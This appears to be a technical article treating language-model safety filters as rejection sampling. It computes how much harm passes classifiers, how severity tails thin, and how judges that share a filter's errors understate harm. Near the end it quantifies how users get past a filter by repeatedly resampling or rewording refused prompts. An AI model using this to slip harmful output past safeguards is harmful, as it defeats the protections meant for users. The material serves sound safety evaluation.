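# Rejection sampling as a safety filter for language models: does it truncate or reweight harmful outputs?

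## Rejection sampling, output filters and the measurement of harm

Rejection sampling is a method of drawing random samples from one probability distribution by drawing candidates from another and discarding some of them. Statisticians use it when they cannot easily sample from the distribution they want. Companies that run language models do something similar to keep harmful answers from users. A second model, the safety classifier, scores each answer for harm, and the system withholds answers that score too high. If such a filter is a case of rejection sampling, the mathematics of the method gives the exact distribution of the answers users receive, including the rare harmful ones that safety evaluations try to count.

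A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program draws one at random according to these probabilities, appends it, and repeats until it draws an end marker. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, including the end marker's. For example, if the first token had probability 0.5, the second 0.2 and the end marker 0.9, the answer has probability 0.09. In this section, p(y|x) is the probability that the base model, meaning the model without a filter, gives answer y to prompt x.

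Operators also choose sampling settings. Temperature flattens or sharpens the token probabilities, and nucleus sampling drops the least likely tokens at each step. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias observe in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022) that all such settings amount to ordinary sampling from an adjusted distribution. So p(y|x) can stand for the model together with its settings.

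### Von Neumann's method

Rejection sampling goes back to Buffon's needle in the eighteenth century, but the usual reference is John von Neumann's *Various Techniques Used in Connection With Random Digits* (1951), a three-page summary that George Forsythe wrote up from a symposium. It includes a method for getting fair tosses from a biased coin, which is to toss the coin twice, keep the first result if the two differ, and reject both and try again if they match. The result is fair because heads-then-tails is as likely as tails-then-heads, but each usable toss takes at least four tosses on average.

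For numbers between 0 and 1 with a desired density f, von Neumann picks a scaling factor a that keeps a × f(X) at or below 1, draws two uniform random numbers X and Y, and rejects the pair if Y is greater than a × f(X). Values of X where f is high survive more often, in exact proportion to f. The modern form, which Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) set out in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, allows any distribution p as the source of candidates, called the proposal:

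1. Find a number M such that target(y) is at most M × p(y) for every y.
2. Draw a candidate y from p.
3. Accept it with probability target(y) / (M × p(y)).
4. If it fails, discard it and return to step 2.

The chance of drawing a given y and then accepting it is p(y) × target(y) / (M × p(y)), which simplifies to target(y)/M. Every outcome's target probability is scaled by the same factor, so the accepted draws follow the target exactly. Summing over all outcomes gives an acceptance probability of 1/M, so each accepted sample takes M draws on average. Because the procedure only discards draws, it can never produce an outcome with p(y) = 0, whatever the target.

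Suppose the proposal is a fair die and the target makes a six half as likely as each other face. The target probabilities are 2/11 for each face from one to five and 1/11 for a six. M is the largest ratio of target to proposal, (2/11)/(1/6) = 12/11. Step 3 always accepts one to five and accepts a six half the time. In 600 rolls with 100 of each face, it keeps 500 low rolls and 50 sixes, so sixes make up 50/550 = 1/11 of the accepted rolls, which matches the target. If the target instead gives a six zero probability, M becomes 6/5, the rule rejects every six, and each remaining face has probability 1/5.

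The method takes a lot of computation when the target and proposal differ greatly. Xiong and colleagues warn that M often grows exponentially with the dimension of the data. Even finding M is computationally demanding for whole answers from a language model. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, skip this step and estimate the acceptance probability from 64 sampled answers.

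### A safety classifier as the acceptance rule

An output filter avoids the problem of finding M because nobody writes down a target first. The designer chooses an acceptance function a(x,y), the probability that the filter lets answer y through, and the target is whatever results. With a classifier score s(x,y) and a threshold t, a(x,y) is 1 when the score is below t and 0 otherwise. The acceptance rate Z(x) is the share of the base model's answers to prompt x that pass. If the system keeps drawing until one passes, users receive answers from the accepted distribution

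q(y|x) = p(y|x) a(x,y) / Z(x).

After a rejection, a system can draw again, show a fixed refusal, or stop the answer partway if the classifier scores text while the model is still writing. Showing a fixed refusal moves the rejected probability onto that single message.

The score is an estimate, and its errors matter most in what follows. Perspective API, a widely deployed commercial detector of toxic (rude or abusive) language, is a well-documented example. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, used it to score the output of several language models, with a threshold of 0.5. Its developers trained it on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites, and calibrated it so that a score can be read as a probability of toxicity. On 100 texts by the model GPT-2, the researchers' judgments agreed with it 80% of the time, compared with 88% on text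 from the web. They also cite evidence that such detectors overestimate toxicity in text that mentions minorities.

An agreement figure combines two kinds of error with very different consequences for a filter. The miss rate m is the share of harmful answers that the filter accepts. The false-alarm rate f is the share of harmless answers that it rejects. Both rates depend on which answers the base model produces, so a classifier can have a low miss rate on one model's output and a high one on another's.

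Measuring either error requires a judge, a person or model whose decisions about which answers are harmful are treated as the truth. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use a trained judge that gives each answer one of five values from 0 to 1, and they count 0.75 and above as harmful. They acknowledge that such judges are fallible. If a test uses the same classifier with the same threshold as both filter and judge, every accepted answer counts as harmless by definition, so the measured miss rate is zero however bad the classifier is.

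### Other procedures with the same name

In language-model research, "rejection sampling" often refers to something other than the statistical method, most commonly best-of-n selection. This means drawing n answers, scoring them with a reward model (a model trained to predict which answers people prefer), and returning the one with the highest score. Xiong and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both point out that this differs from the statistical method. Best-of-n compares answers with each other and always returns one. If all n are harmful, the user gets the least bad of them, whereas a threshold filter would reject them all.

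The two procedures become equivalent in one limiting case. In the version of rejection sampling that Liu and colleagues use, the probability of accepting an answer falls exponentially with the gap between its reward and the best reward available, at a rate set by a parameter β. Nearly every answer is accepted when β is very large, but as β approaches zero only the highest-reward answer is accepted, which is the same as best-of-n.

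Developers also use the term "rejection sampling" for a training method. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as generating several answers per prompt, typically 10 to 30 or more, selecting the best by reward, and training the model further on those. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's developers used this method for the early versions of their chat model, before they added reinforcement learning. Some versions of the method also set an absolute threshold. In *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026), the best of several sampled chains of reasoning enters the training data only if it improves the model's prediction over having no reasoning at all. All of these methods change the base model's distribution p(y|x), while an output filter leaves it unchanged.

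The accept step in speculative decoding is mathematically closer to von Neumann's rejection sampling, but its purpose is further from a filter's. Speculative decoding speeds up a large model by having a small draft model generate tokens, which the large model then checks in parallel. The program keeps a token if the large model gives it at least as much probability as the draft model did. Otherwise, it keeps the token with probability equal to the large model's probability divided by the draft's. After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens to which the draft gave too little probability, in proportion to each shortfall. Suppose the draft gives tokens A and B probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the large model gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The program keeps half the As and all the Bs, and replaces every rejected A with a B, so the final probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7, the same as the large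 model's.

*Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (2023) calls this step "modified rejection sampling". Leviathan and colleagues proved that the output has the same distribution as the large model's alone, and they measured a speed-up of two to three times. *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that the guarantee holds however poor the draft model is. Because the step is designed to preserve the large model's distribution, it offers no protection against anything harmful that model would have written.

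### What harm evaluations report

The simplest measure is the average harm rate h, the share of the base model's answers that are truly harmful across a set of prompts. Evaluations estimate h by the share of answers that a judge flags. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) lists this measure as "toxic fraction". The average doesn't show how harm is spread across prompts. A model with a harm rate of 1% might give a harmful answer to every prompt one time in a hundred, or it might always give harmful answers to one prompt in a hundred and never to the rest.

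Query risk, the probability r that one sampled answer to a given prompt is harmful, separates the two cases. Angell and colleagues estimate it for each prompt. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the same quantity the elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*.

One prompt may receive many answers, because many people ask the same thing or one person keeps asking. The chance that a single answer is harmless is 1 − r. If the draws are independent, the chance that all n are harmless is (1 − r)^n, and so the chance of at least one harmful answer is

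1 − (1 − r)^n.

With r = 0.001 this is about 1% for ten answers and 63% for a thousand. The formula is close to n × r while n × r is small, but n × r increasingly overestimates the chance as it grows. Angell and colleagues give the example of a million queries a day, each with a risk of one in a million. The expected number of harmful answers is one a day, but the chance of at least one on a given day is 63%. For prompts with different risks, Jones and colleagues multiply the (1 − r) factors together and subtract the product from 1. They call the result the aggregate risk.

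Gehman and colleagues reported this kind of number as "toxicity probability", the chance of at least one toxic text in 25. For GPT-2 on non-toxic prompts it was 48%. If every prompt carried the same risk, the chance r that a single text is toxic would be only about 2.6%; if risk varies between prompts, the average must be higher. That is compatible with the 4.2% of GPT-2 outputs above the same threshold in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026).

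The companion measure, the expected maximum score, is the highest toxicity score among n answers, averaged over repeated draws. It too rises with n, as *Aya Model* (2024) cautions. For the same GPT-2 model without any prompt, it was 0.44 over 25 texts and 0.65 over 100. Neither measure is very informative without the value of n.

Definitions of the same metric also vary between papers. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) describes toxicity probability as an average score, but this does not match its own results. On toxic prompts, it reports a toxicity probability of 98% for Gemma 7B and an expected maximum toxicity of 0.84. An average cannot exceed a maximum, whereas the metric's original definition is consistent with these figures.

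The remaining quantity is the worst case found by search. A red team, meaning people or programs that deliberately attack a system, looks for the most harmful prompts and reports either the highest risk it found or whether any attack worked. Jones and colleagues define a milder measure, the worst-query risk, which is the largest query risk among n prompts drawn at random from some distribution. An attacker who learns from each failure may find prompts far worse than any in such a sample.

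### Two meanings of "tail"

Researchers use "the tail" of a model's outputs in two senses. The first is outputs that the model rarely produces. Angell and colleagues use the word this way for harmful answers that may appear only after 10,000 or more samples, and Jones and colleagues apply it to the rare prompts with the highest risk. Rarity in this sense has to describe a class of answers, because nearly every individual long answer is extremely improbable. The second sense is harms that are unusually severe, or at least score as severe. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* uses "tail" for the texts that score above 0.5.

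Removing unlikely text does not necessarily remove harmful text. Gehman and colleagues generated their texts with nucleus sampling, which removes the least likely tokens at every step, and still found abundant toxicity. A threshold filter, by contrast, uses only the harm score and ignores p(y|x), so a rare answer passes as easily as a common one if its score is low.

### Truncation and reweighting

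Let S be a set of possible answers to a prompt x, and suppose the base model gives S a probability above zero. A filter truncates S if the accepted distribution gives S probability zero. It reweights S if it changes the probability of S without making it zero. With a die, a filter that rejects every six truncates the sixes, and one that rejects only some of them reweights them.

The same rule can truncate one set of texts and reweight another. Gehman and colleagues tried a word filter on GPT-2 that set the probability of every word on a list of slurs and profanities to zero. It worked token by token, whereas a safety classifier usually judges longer stretches of text. The word filter eliminated texts containing listed words, but it made texts that Perspective API scored as toxic only somewhat rarer. On non-toxic prompts, the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 generations fell from 48%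 to 43%.

A classifier with a threshold works far better than a word list, but the same logic applies. It truncates the set of answers that score at or above t by construction. It truncates the set of truly harmful answers only if every harmful answer the base model can produce scores that high, so that m = 0. If m is above zero, harmful answers remain possible, and resampling makes each one that the filter misses slightly more probable. The remaining questions are whether real filters truncate harmful answers or only reweight them, and how much harm is left when they only reweight.

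## How an acceptance rule changes the distribution of outputs

The formula for the accepted distribution comes from adding up the ways an answer can reach the user. On any single try, the system draws answer y and accepts it with probability p(y|x)a(x,y). The sum of this over all possible answers is the acceptance rate Z(x), so a try fails with probability 1 − Z(x). The system shows y on try k if the first k − 1 tries fail and try k produces y, which has probability

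(1 − Z(x))^(k−1) × p(y|x) a(x,y).

Over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the factors (1 − Z)^(k−1) form a geometric series that adds up to 1/Z. Hence

q(y|x) = p(y|x) a(x,y) / Z(x).

The average number of tries is also 1/Z(x). Both results assume that the system can keep trying for as long as it needs to.

### What a yes-or-no filter preserves

A yes-or-no filter has a = 1 for every answer it accepts, so it divides the probabilities of those answers by the same Z, and any two of them keep their relative odds. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that is 100 times more likely to produce a sentence placing the origin of potato farming in South America than one placing it in Africa. If both sentences pass the filter, the first is still exactly 100 times more likely afterwards.

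A harmful answer that the filter misses also becomes 1/Z times as likely, where Z is the acceptance rate, like everything else that passes. This is an increase of about 3% when the acceptance rate is 97%, but a fivefold increase when it is 20%. In *Optimal Budgeted Rejection Sampling for Generative Models*, Verine, Pydi and colleagues (2023) prove that if the acceptance rate is at least 1/K, no answer becomes more than K times as likely. This holds for any acceptance function, including those that accept answers with probabilities between 0 and 1. Conversely, for any distribution within that limit, some acceptance function with a rate of at least 1/K produces it.

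Statisticians often measure how far one distribution is from another with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL(q‖p) is the average of log(q(y|x)/p(y|x)) over answers drawn from q, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. Under a yes-or-no filter, the ratio inside the logarithm is 1/Z for every answer that q can produce, so

KL(q‖p) = −log Z.

At Z = 0.97, KL(q‖p) is about 0.03, using natural logarithms. Kim and colleagues show that q is the closest distribution to p that satisfies the filter. For any distribution u that produces only acceptable answers, KL(u‖p) = KL(u‖q) + KL(q‖p). Since KL(u‖q) is never negative, u cannot be closer to p than q is.

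A small divergence means that the filter has changed little of the model's behavior. It is not evidence of safety, because under a hard rule it depends only on Z. A filter that rejects 3% of answers because they are dangerous has the same divergence as one that rejects 3% because they mention a harmless topic. For a soft rule, which accepts some answers with a probability between 0 and 1, the divergence has an extra term, the average of log a(x,y) under q. This term is never positive, so the divergence is at most −log Z.

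Other ways of avoiding the rejected answers give different distributions. Kim and colleagues point out that fine-tuning never makes the probability of a token exactly zero, so training alone can reweight answers but cannot truncate them. Blocking forbidden words as the model writes does truncate, but it also changes the relative probabilities of the remaining answers. Suppose a model begins half its answers with A and half with B, and 90% of the A answers and none of the B answers go on to use a forbidden word. If a filter rejects whole answers, 0.05/0.55, or 9%, of the accepted answers begin with A. If the program instead blocks the word during writing, half the answers still begin with A.

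Kim and colleagues also prove that for some models and filters, no efficient token-by-token model matches q exactly unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. A trained model can still come close to q, and the KL identity then guarantees a minimum acceptance rate. *ThinkSafe* (2026) derives that if the accepted distribution has a KL divergence of δ from the trained model, the filter accepts at least e^(−δ) of that model's answers, or 99% when δ = 0.01. That 99% can include harmful answers that the filter misses.

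### How much harm is left

The harm that remains depends on the harm rate h, the miss rate m and the false-alarm rate f. Of all the base model's answers to a prompt, a share hm is harmful and passes, and a share (1 − h)(1 − f) is harmless and passes. The acceptance rate is the sum of the two, and the harm rate after filtering is

hm / (hm + (1 − h)(1 − f)).

If 10,000 answers have a harm rate of 1%, a filter with a miss rate of 5% and a false-alarm rate of 2% passes 5 of the 100 harmful answers and 9,702 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Users therefore receive 5 harmful answers in 9,707, or about 0.05%. The filter reduces the harm rate nineteenfold, but a service that shows a million answers would still show about 515 harmful ones.

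The effect is simpler in terms of odds, the number of harmful answers per harmless one. The odds are h/(1 − h) before filtering, and the filter multiplies them by

m / (1 − f).

In the example, the factor is 0.05/0.98, or about 0.051, so odds of 1 to 99 become 1 to 1,940. The filter truncates harm only if m = 0, which makes the factor zero. If m = 1 − f, the factor is 1, and the filter does no better than rejecting at random because it accepts harmful and harmless answers at the same rate.

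False alarms matter here because the system replaces every answer it rejects. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested general-purpose language models as moderators on seven safety benchmarks, with about equal numbers of harmful and harmless items. Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B had almost the same miss rate, 7.5% and 7.7%, but Gemma flagged 27% of the harmless items and Llama 85%. If 1% of answers are harmful before filtering, the formula gives 0.10% after filtering with Gemma and 0.51% with Llama. Llama would reject many more harmless answers, so the system would have to draw more often, and each new draw is another chance for a harmful answer to get through. If the system showed a refusal instead of drawing again, false alarms would annoy users but would not add harmful answers.

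A filter that misses only 5% of harmful answers is realistic, at least for clear-cut, synthetic examples like those in *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026). It compared 33 moderation systems, and the leading ones on model outputs detected 94.3% to 96.1% of harmful answers, with false-alarm rates between 0% and 6.9%. Of the top two, Ministral-3B missed 3.9% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 6.9% of harmless ones, while Qwen3Guard missed 4.2% and raised no false alarms. Either would cut a harm rate of 1% to about 0.042%, but Ministral-3B would also reject about 7% of the harmless answers.

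Subtle harm is harder to catch. *SITO* (2026) tested a commercial text-safety service on cases such as app fraud and the recruitment of money mules. The service missed 11.4% of the harmful English cases at a false-alarm rate of 1.3%, which would leave a harm rate of 0.12% in the same calculation. Across the whole test, it detected 93.6% of overt cases and 88.2% of subtle ones. The same filter would therefore be less effective for a model whose harmful answers are mostly subtle.

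All these calculations use the values of h, m and f for a single prompt. Averages over many prompts can differ from these results because the acceptance rate varies between prompts.

### Density ratios and harm scores

Researchers were training acceptance functions before anyone put safety classifiers on chatbots, but for a different purpose. They wanted generated images to look more like real ones. Azadi, Olsson and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator Rejection Sampling*, worked with generative adversarial networks, in which a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. If the discriminator sees equal numbers of both and learns perfectly, the probability it gives that image y is real is

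D(y) = target(y) / (target(y) + p(y)).

Rearranging gives D/(1 − D) = target(y)/p(y), the density ratio that von Neumann's method requires. Dividing this ratio by M, its largest value, converts the discriminator's output into an acceptance probability. An image with D = 0.8 has a ratio of 4, so if M is 10, the sampler keeps it 40% of the time.

Azadi and colleagues acknowledge that this relies on strict assumptions. Real discriminators are imperfect, and M is unknown, so they estimated it from 10,000 samples. In one set of 20,000 generated images, 98.9% had an acceptance probability below one in 10,000. They added an adjustable constant that raises the acceptance rate, but the outputs then no longer follow the target exactly. Even so, in a test with 25 clusters of points, the method raised the share of generated points close to a cluster from 70% to 90% without losing any clusters.

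In *Resampled Priors for Variational Autoencoders*, Bauer and Mnih (2018) trained the acceptance function directly, without a discriminator. Their neural network outputs an acceptance probability a for each candidate, and it is trained so that the accepted distribution, p × a/Z, fits samples from the target. In a two-dimensional example, a network with one layer of ten units learned to cut away the parts of the proposal's tails that were not needed to match the target. Multiplying a by a constant does not change the accepted distribution, because Z changes by the same factor, but it does change the number of draws. In their image models, the acceptance rate was between 1.1% and 2.3%, which means an average of 43 to 91 draws per accepted sample if tries are unlimited.

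When the number of draws is limited, the exact rule is no longer the best. Verine and colleagues show that, for a fixed average number of draws, the accepted distribution comes closest to the target if the sampler multiplies every exact acceptance probability by a constant and caps the result at 1. This holds for the KL divergence and a wide family of similar measures. *Implicit Variational Rejection Sampling* (2026) also uses a discriminator to set the acceptance probability. The discriminator trains for only five to ten passes between updates of the proposal, because full convergence turned out to be unnecessary.

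A safety classifier estimates harm without regard to p(y|x). Suppose a model uses a harmless phrase far more often than people do. A density-ratio filter with human text as its target would reject many of the answers that contain the phrase, while a harm filter would accept them all. If 1% of the human text is harmful, 1% of the outputs a perfect density-ratio filter accepts would be harmful too, because they would match the distribution of the human text.

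The two kinds of classifier coincide for one choice of target. Suppose a classifier outputs P(safe|x,y), the probability that a randomly chosen annotator would label answer y "safe", and suppose these probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they are correct as frequencies. If the filter accepts each answer with exactly this probability, then Z is the overall share of answers that would get the label, P(safe|x), and

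q(y|x) = p(y|x) P(safe|x,y) / P(safe|x) = p(y|x, safe).

By Bayes' rule, the accepted distribution is exactly the model's distribution conditioned on the label "safe": p(y|x, safe) = p(y|x) P(safe|x,y)/P(safe|x). Dividing both sides by p(y|x) shows that P(safe|x,y)/P(safe|x) is the density ratio between the model's safe-labeled answers and all its answers.

Conditioning on a label means conditioning on only one annotator's opinion, and another annotator may disagree. The probabilities are all 0 or 1 only if every annotator would agree about every answer, in which case the soft rule becomes a yes-or-no filter with no errors.

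### Soft and hard rules compared

Suppose, for example, that a classifier can sort a model's answers into three groups but cannot tell harmful from harmless answers within a group. The low-risk group contains 90% of answers, each with a 0.001 chance of being harmful. The middle group contains 8%, each with a 0.10 chance, and the high-risk group contains 2%, each with a 0.95 chance. Overall, 2.79% of answers are harmful. The soft rule accepts answers from the three groups with probabilities of 0.999, 0.90 and 0.05. A threshold of 0.5 rejects the high-risk group, and a threshold of 0.05 also rejects the middle group.

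| Rule | Answers rejected | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Harm after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept with the probability of "safe" | 2.8% | 32% | 0.9% | 0.93% |
| Threshold of 0.5 | 2.0% | 32% | 0.1% | 0.91% |
| Threshold of 0.05 | 10.0% | 3.2% | 7.5% | 0.10% |

The soft rule rejects more answers than the 0.5 threshold but leaves slightly more harm, because it accepts one in twenty high-risk answers and rejects some of the middle group, where nine in ten answers are harmless. For a given number of rejections, a filter leaves the least harm if it rejects the riskiest answers first. Otherwise, rejecting a riskier answer in place of a safer one would lower the harm without changing Z. A hard rule that also rejected 2.8% of answers, taking the extra ones from the middle group, would leave 0.83% harm.

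Azadi and colleagues considered a threshold for their images but decided against it because they wanted to match a target distribution. If a generator produces some kind of image too often, but the target also contains it, the filter should keep some of those images. A threshold removes them all, and in their illustration with a bell-shaped target it under-represents the tails. Matching a target therefore requires a soft rule, but a hard rule is better for removing harm because the operator doesn't need to keep any harmful answers.

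None of the three rules truncates harmful outputs. The 0.05 threshold still accepts the low-risk group, where 0.10% of answers are harmful. The classifier gives every answer in that group the same score, so no threshold can separate the harmful ones from the rest. Getting below 0.10% would require a better classifier or a filter that rejects everything.

Soft rules also depend more on the quality of the score, because they use its actual value, while a threshold requires only that the scores be in the right order and the cutoff in the right place. Hu found that all six general-purpose models tested were overconfident. Rescaling each model's confidence with a single fitted number reduced the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any flagging decisions. The same correction could greatly change what a soft rule accepts, but a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would behave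 as before. Good calibration does not guarantee a good filter. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest calibration error of the five ranked models but missed 54% of the harmful items.

Scores calibrated on a benchmark where half the items are harmful can also overstate the risk in a model's actual output. On the benchmark, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that the item is harmful. If harmful answers make up only 1% of a model's output, and harmful and harmless answers otherwise look the same as in the benchmark, the odds become 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%. A soft rule that used the uncorrected score would reject 90% of the answers with this score, although about 92% of them are harmless.

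A threshold can misclassify cases even when the score ranks every harmful case above every harmless one. The service's risk score did this for the gambling cases in *SITO*, so some cutoff would have separated them perfectly, but the rule based on the service's recommended action missed 14.4% of the harmful cases.

### The tail of severe harms

A harm rate counts every harmful answer equally, whether it is an insult or instructions for a weapon. Averages of more detailed scores can also hide the worst cases. *SHARP* (2026), which measures social harms from language models, compares each model's average risk with its average over the worst 5% of cases. Mistral Large averaged 1.3 overall and 6.0 in the worst 5%, and models with similar overall averages differed widely in their worst cases. A filter's effect on severe harms must therefore be calculated separately.

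The worrying case is a power law, in which severe events become rarer slowly enough that they can account for most of the total damage. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), on insurance for AI agents, warns that losses could take this heavy-tailed form if developers make little effort to control extreme risks. The derivation below assumes that form, which the paper presents as a future possibility rather than a measured result.

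Suppose harmful answers have severities from 1 upwards, and the share with severity above s is s^(−α). A larger α means a thinner tail. The corresponding density is α s^(−α−1). Suppose also that the filter notices severe harm more easily, so that its miss rate falls as a power of severity, m(s) = m₁ s^(−β), where m₁ is the miss rate at severity 1. The accepted harmful answers have a density proportional to the product of the two, and the share of all harmful answers that pass the filter with severity above s is

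m₁ × α/(α + β) × s^(−(α+β)).

Dividing by Z rescales the distribution without changing its exponent. The filter increases the exponent from α to α + β, so the tail is thinner but never reaches zero.

With α = 2, β = 1 and m₁ = 20%, a million harmful answers from the base model include 10,000 with severity above 10 and 100 with severity above 100. Filtering reduces the number above 10 by a factor of 75, to about 133, and the expected number above 100 by a factor of 750, to 0.13. A large enough service would still eventually release an answer with severity above 100, about once for every 7.5 million harmful answers its base model writes.

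The same change of exponent occurs in a geometric problem. *Hard-core thinnings of germ-grain models with power-law grain sizes* (Kuronen and Leskelä, 2012) analyzes spheres with power-law sizes that are scattered at random through space, then deleted until none overlap. In one version, each sphere gets a random weight and is kept only if its weight is higher than that of every sphere it overlaps. Large spheres overlap more neighbors, so their chance of being kept falls as a power of their radius. In d dimensions, the exponent of the size distribution rises from α to α + d, so the tail is thinner but still follows a power law. When the rule favors small spheres instead, the chance of being kept falls much faster with size, and the remaining sizes have an exponential tail. Even this tail has no end point, which would require the chance of being kept to be exactly zero above some size.

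The question for a safety filter, then, is how its miss rate changes at the highest severities. *BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the most direct evidence. Its test set contains 988 model responses, and people sorted the harmful ones into four levels of severity. GPT-4o detected 21.1% of the responses at level 1, 68.5% at level 2, 93.4% at level 3 and 93.3% at level 4. Its miss rate therefore fell steeply up to level 3 and then stayed just under 7%. Some older classifiers did slightly worse at level 4 than at level 3, while the paper's own model improved slightly, from 95.2% to 96.7%.

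Four ordered levels are too few to fit an exponent. But if the miss rate levels off, β is zero in the part of the tail that matters most, and the filter only scales that part down by a constant factor. A filter that misses 7% of the worst answers would leave that part of the tail with the same shape and about 7% of its original height.

Raising the threshold would not deal with the mild cases first, either. Yin and colleagues found that a classifier's probability of "unsafe" is only weakly related to severity. They ranked the responses to each of 279 prompts by probability and by severity, and the two rankings disagreed on 56 prompts for LlamaGuard3, 70 for MD-Judge and 80 for their own model. A filter that has to stop the worst answers therefore needs a separate severity score.

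The severity of real harms may also have an upper limit. *Probability Distributions in Complex Systems* (2007) stresses that most power laws in data hold only over a finite range of sizes. If harm has a maximum severity, the tail of the severity distribution ends there even without a filter.

### When the judge shares the filter's errors

The analysis so far has used the filter's true miss rate, but evaluators only see what their judge flags. If the judge is identical to the filter, it flags nothing the filter accepted, so the filter appears to truncate harmful outputs. A perfect judge would find every miss and show that the filter only reweights them. Most judges fall between these two cases, and the result depends on how much their mistakes overlap with the filter's.

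Suppose the filter and the judge each miss 5% of harmful answers, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors on those answers. The share of harmful answers that both miss is

0.05² + ρ × 0.05 × 0.95.

In the earlier example, 5 harmful answers in 9,707 got past the filter. The judge would flag the following number of them on average:

| Correlation of errors | Harmful answers flagged, out of 5 | Measured harm rate |
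|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.75 | 0.049% |
| 0.07 | 4.4 | 0.046% |
| 0.56 | 2.1 | 0.022% |
| 1 | 0 | 0% |

The true harm rate is 0.052% in every row. The table leaves out harmless answers that the judge flags by mistake. If the judge wrongly flagged 2% of harmless answers, and its errors were independent of the filter's, there would be about 194 of these, so evaluators would have to check the flagged answers by hand before counting them.

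The two middle correlations come from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They asked language models which of two responses was better and compared the models' mistakes. Three leading models from different companies were right 91% to 93% of the time on a general benchmark, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. On pairs from a safety dataset, accuracy was only 71% and the average correlation was 0.60. The correlation between a leading model and a smaller open one was 0.07 on the general benchmark. Choosing the better of two responses is a different task from deciding whether one answer is harmful, so the table shows how large the effect could be but doesn't measure it.

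Evidence is mixed on whether choosing a judge from another company makes it more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports more correlated errors among models from the same developer, whereas Hossain and colleagues found leading models from different companies about as correlated as three models from Google's Gemini family. Both studies found more correlation among more accurate models, so evaluators who choose the most accurate judge available, as they naturally would, may get a less independent one.

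A different type of judge may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialized decision models, which are cheaper and faster, on grading tasks. The language models also made nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. However, *ShallowDefend* (2026) found only moderate correlations between the verdicts of different judges of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and the judges disagreed on a substantial fraction of individual answers. Correlated verdicts don't imply correlated errors, because two judges agree whenever both are right. But with this much disagreement, the measured harm rate can depend on the choice of judge.

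Errors can also be related through the test data. When Waibl and colleagues first ran their benchmark, the small Mistral model detected about 97% of the harmful examples, well ahead of every other system. Another Mistral model had written the synthetic examples, and the researchers suspected that the classifier was picking up its own family's writing style, so they had an unrelated model paraphrase the text. Detection fell to 94%, doubling the miss rate from about 3% to 6%, while no other system's score changed much.

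## Where language-model filtering departs from rejection sampling

The formula for the accepted distribution q assumes that the program draws complete answers to one fixed prompt, scores each one, and keeps drawing until one passes. Real systems often change one or more of these steps, and the changes affect how much harm reaches users.

### Refusing instead of drawing again

Between refusing at once and drawing forever, a system can allow R tries and refuse if they all fail. Each try fails with probability 1 − Z(x), so the chance of a refusal is (1 − Z)^R. A successful try gives the same mix of answers whichever try it is, so the chance that the user receives a particular answer y is

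(1 − (1 − Z)^R) × q(y|x).

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) prove this formula in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* as a step in analyzing a sampler that combines several models. The limit on tries changes how often users get an answer, but not the relative frequencies of the accepted answers.

The base model's rate of harmful answers matters a lot on dangerous prompts. Suppose 90% of its answers to a prompt are harmful, and the filter has a miss rate of 1% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. Of 1,000 draws, the filter accepts 9 of the 900 harmful answers and 98 of the 100 harmless ones. The acceptance rate is 10.7%, and 8.4% of the accepted answers are harmful.

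| Tries allowed | Refusal | Harmless answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.3% | 9.8% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 56.8% | 39.6% | 3.6% |
| 20 | 10.4% | 82.1% | 7.5% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 91.6% | 8.4% |

Redrawing until an output passes the filter, instead of refusing after the first rejection, multiplies the chance of a harmful answer by 1/Z, which is a little over nine here. The choice makes little difference on a safer prompt. In the earlier example with a harm rate of 1% and a miss rate of 5%, the chance of a harmful answer is 0.050% with immediate refusal and 0.052% with unlimited tries.

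In the extreme case, every answer to a prompt is harmful. If the filter misses 1% of harmful answers, a system that refuses after the first rejection shows a harmful answer 1% of the time. A system that resamples until the filter accepts an answer always shows a harmful one, after 100 tries on average. Lowering the miss rate to 0.1% raises that average to 1,000 tries, but the system still always shows a harmful answer.

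A weakness of refusal is that the user can ask again. Someone who repeats a refused prompt until an answer appears is resampling by hand, and will get a harmful answer 8.4% of the time, whatever limit the operator chose. Someone who wants a harmful answer can also ignore the harmless ones and keep asking. At 0.9% per request, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 100 requests is 1 − 0.991^100, or about 60%. The operator could store each refusal and return it whenever the same prompt comes back, but the user could then reword the prompt.

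### Acceptance rates that differ between prompts

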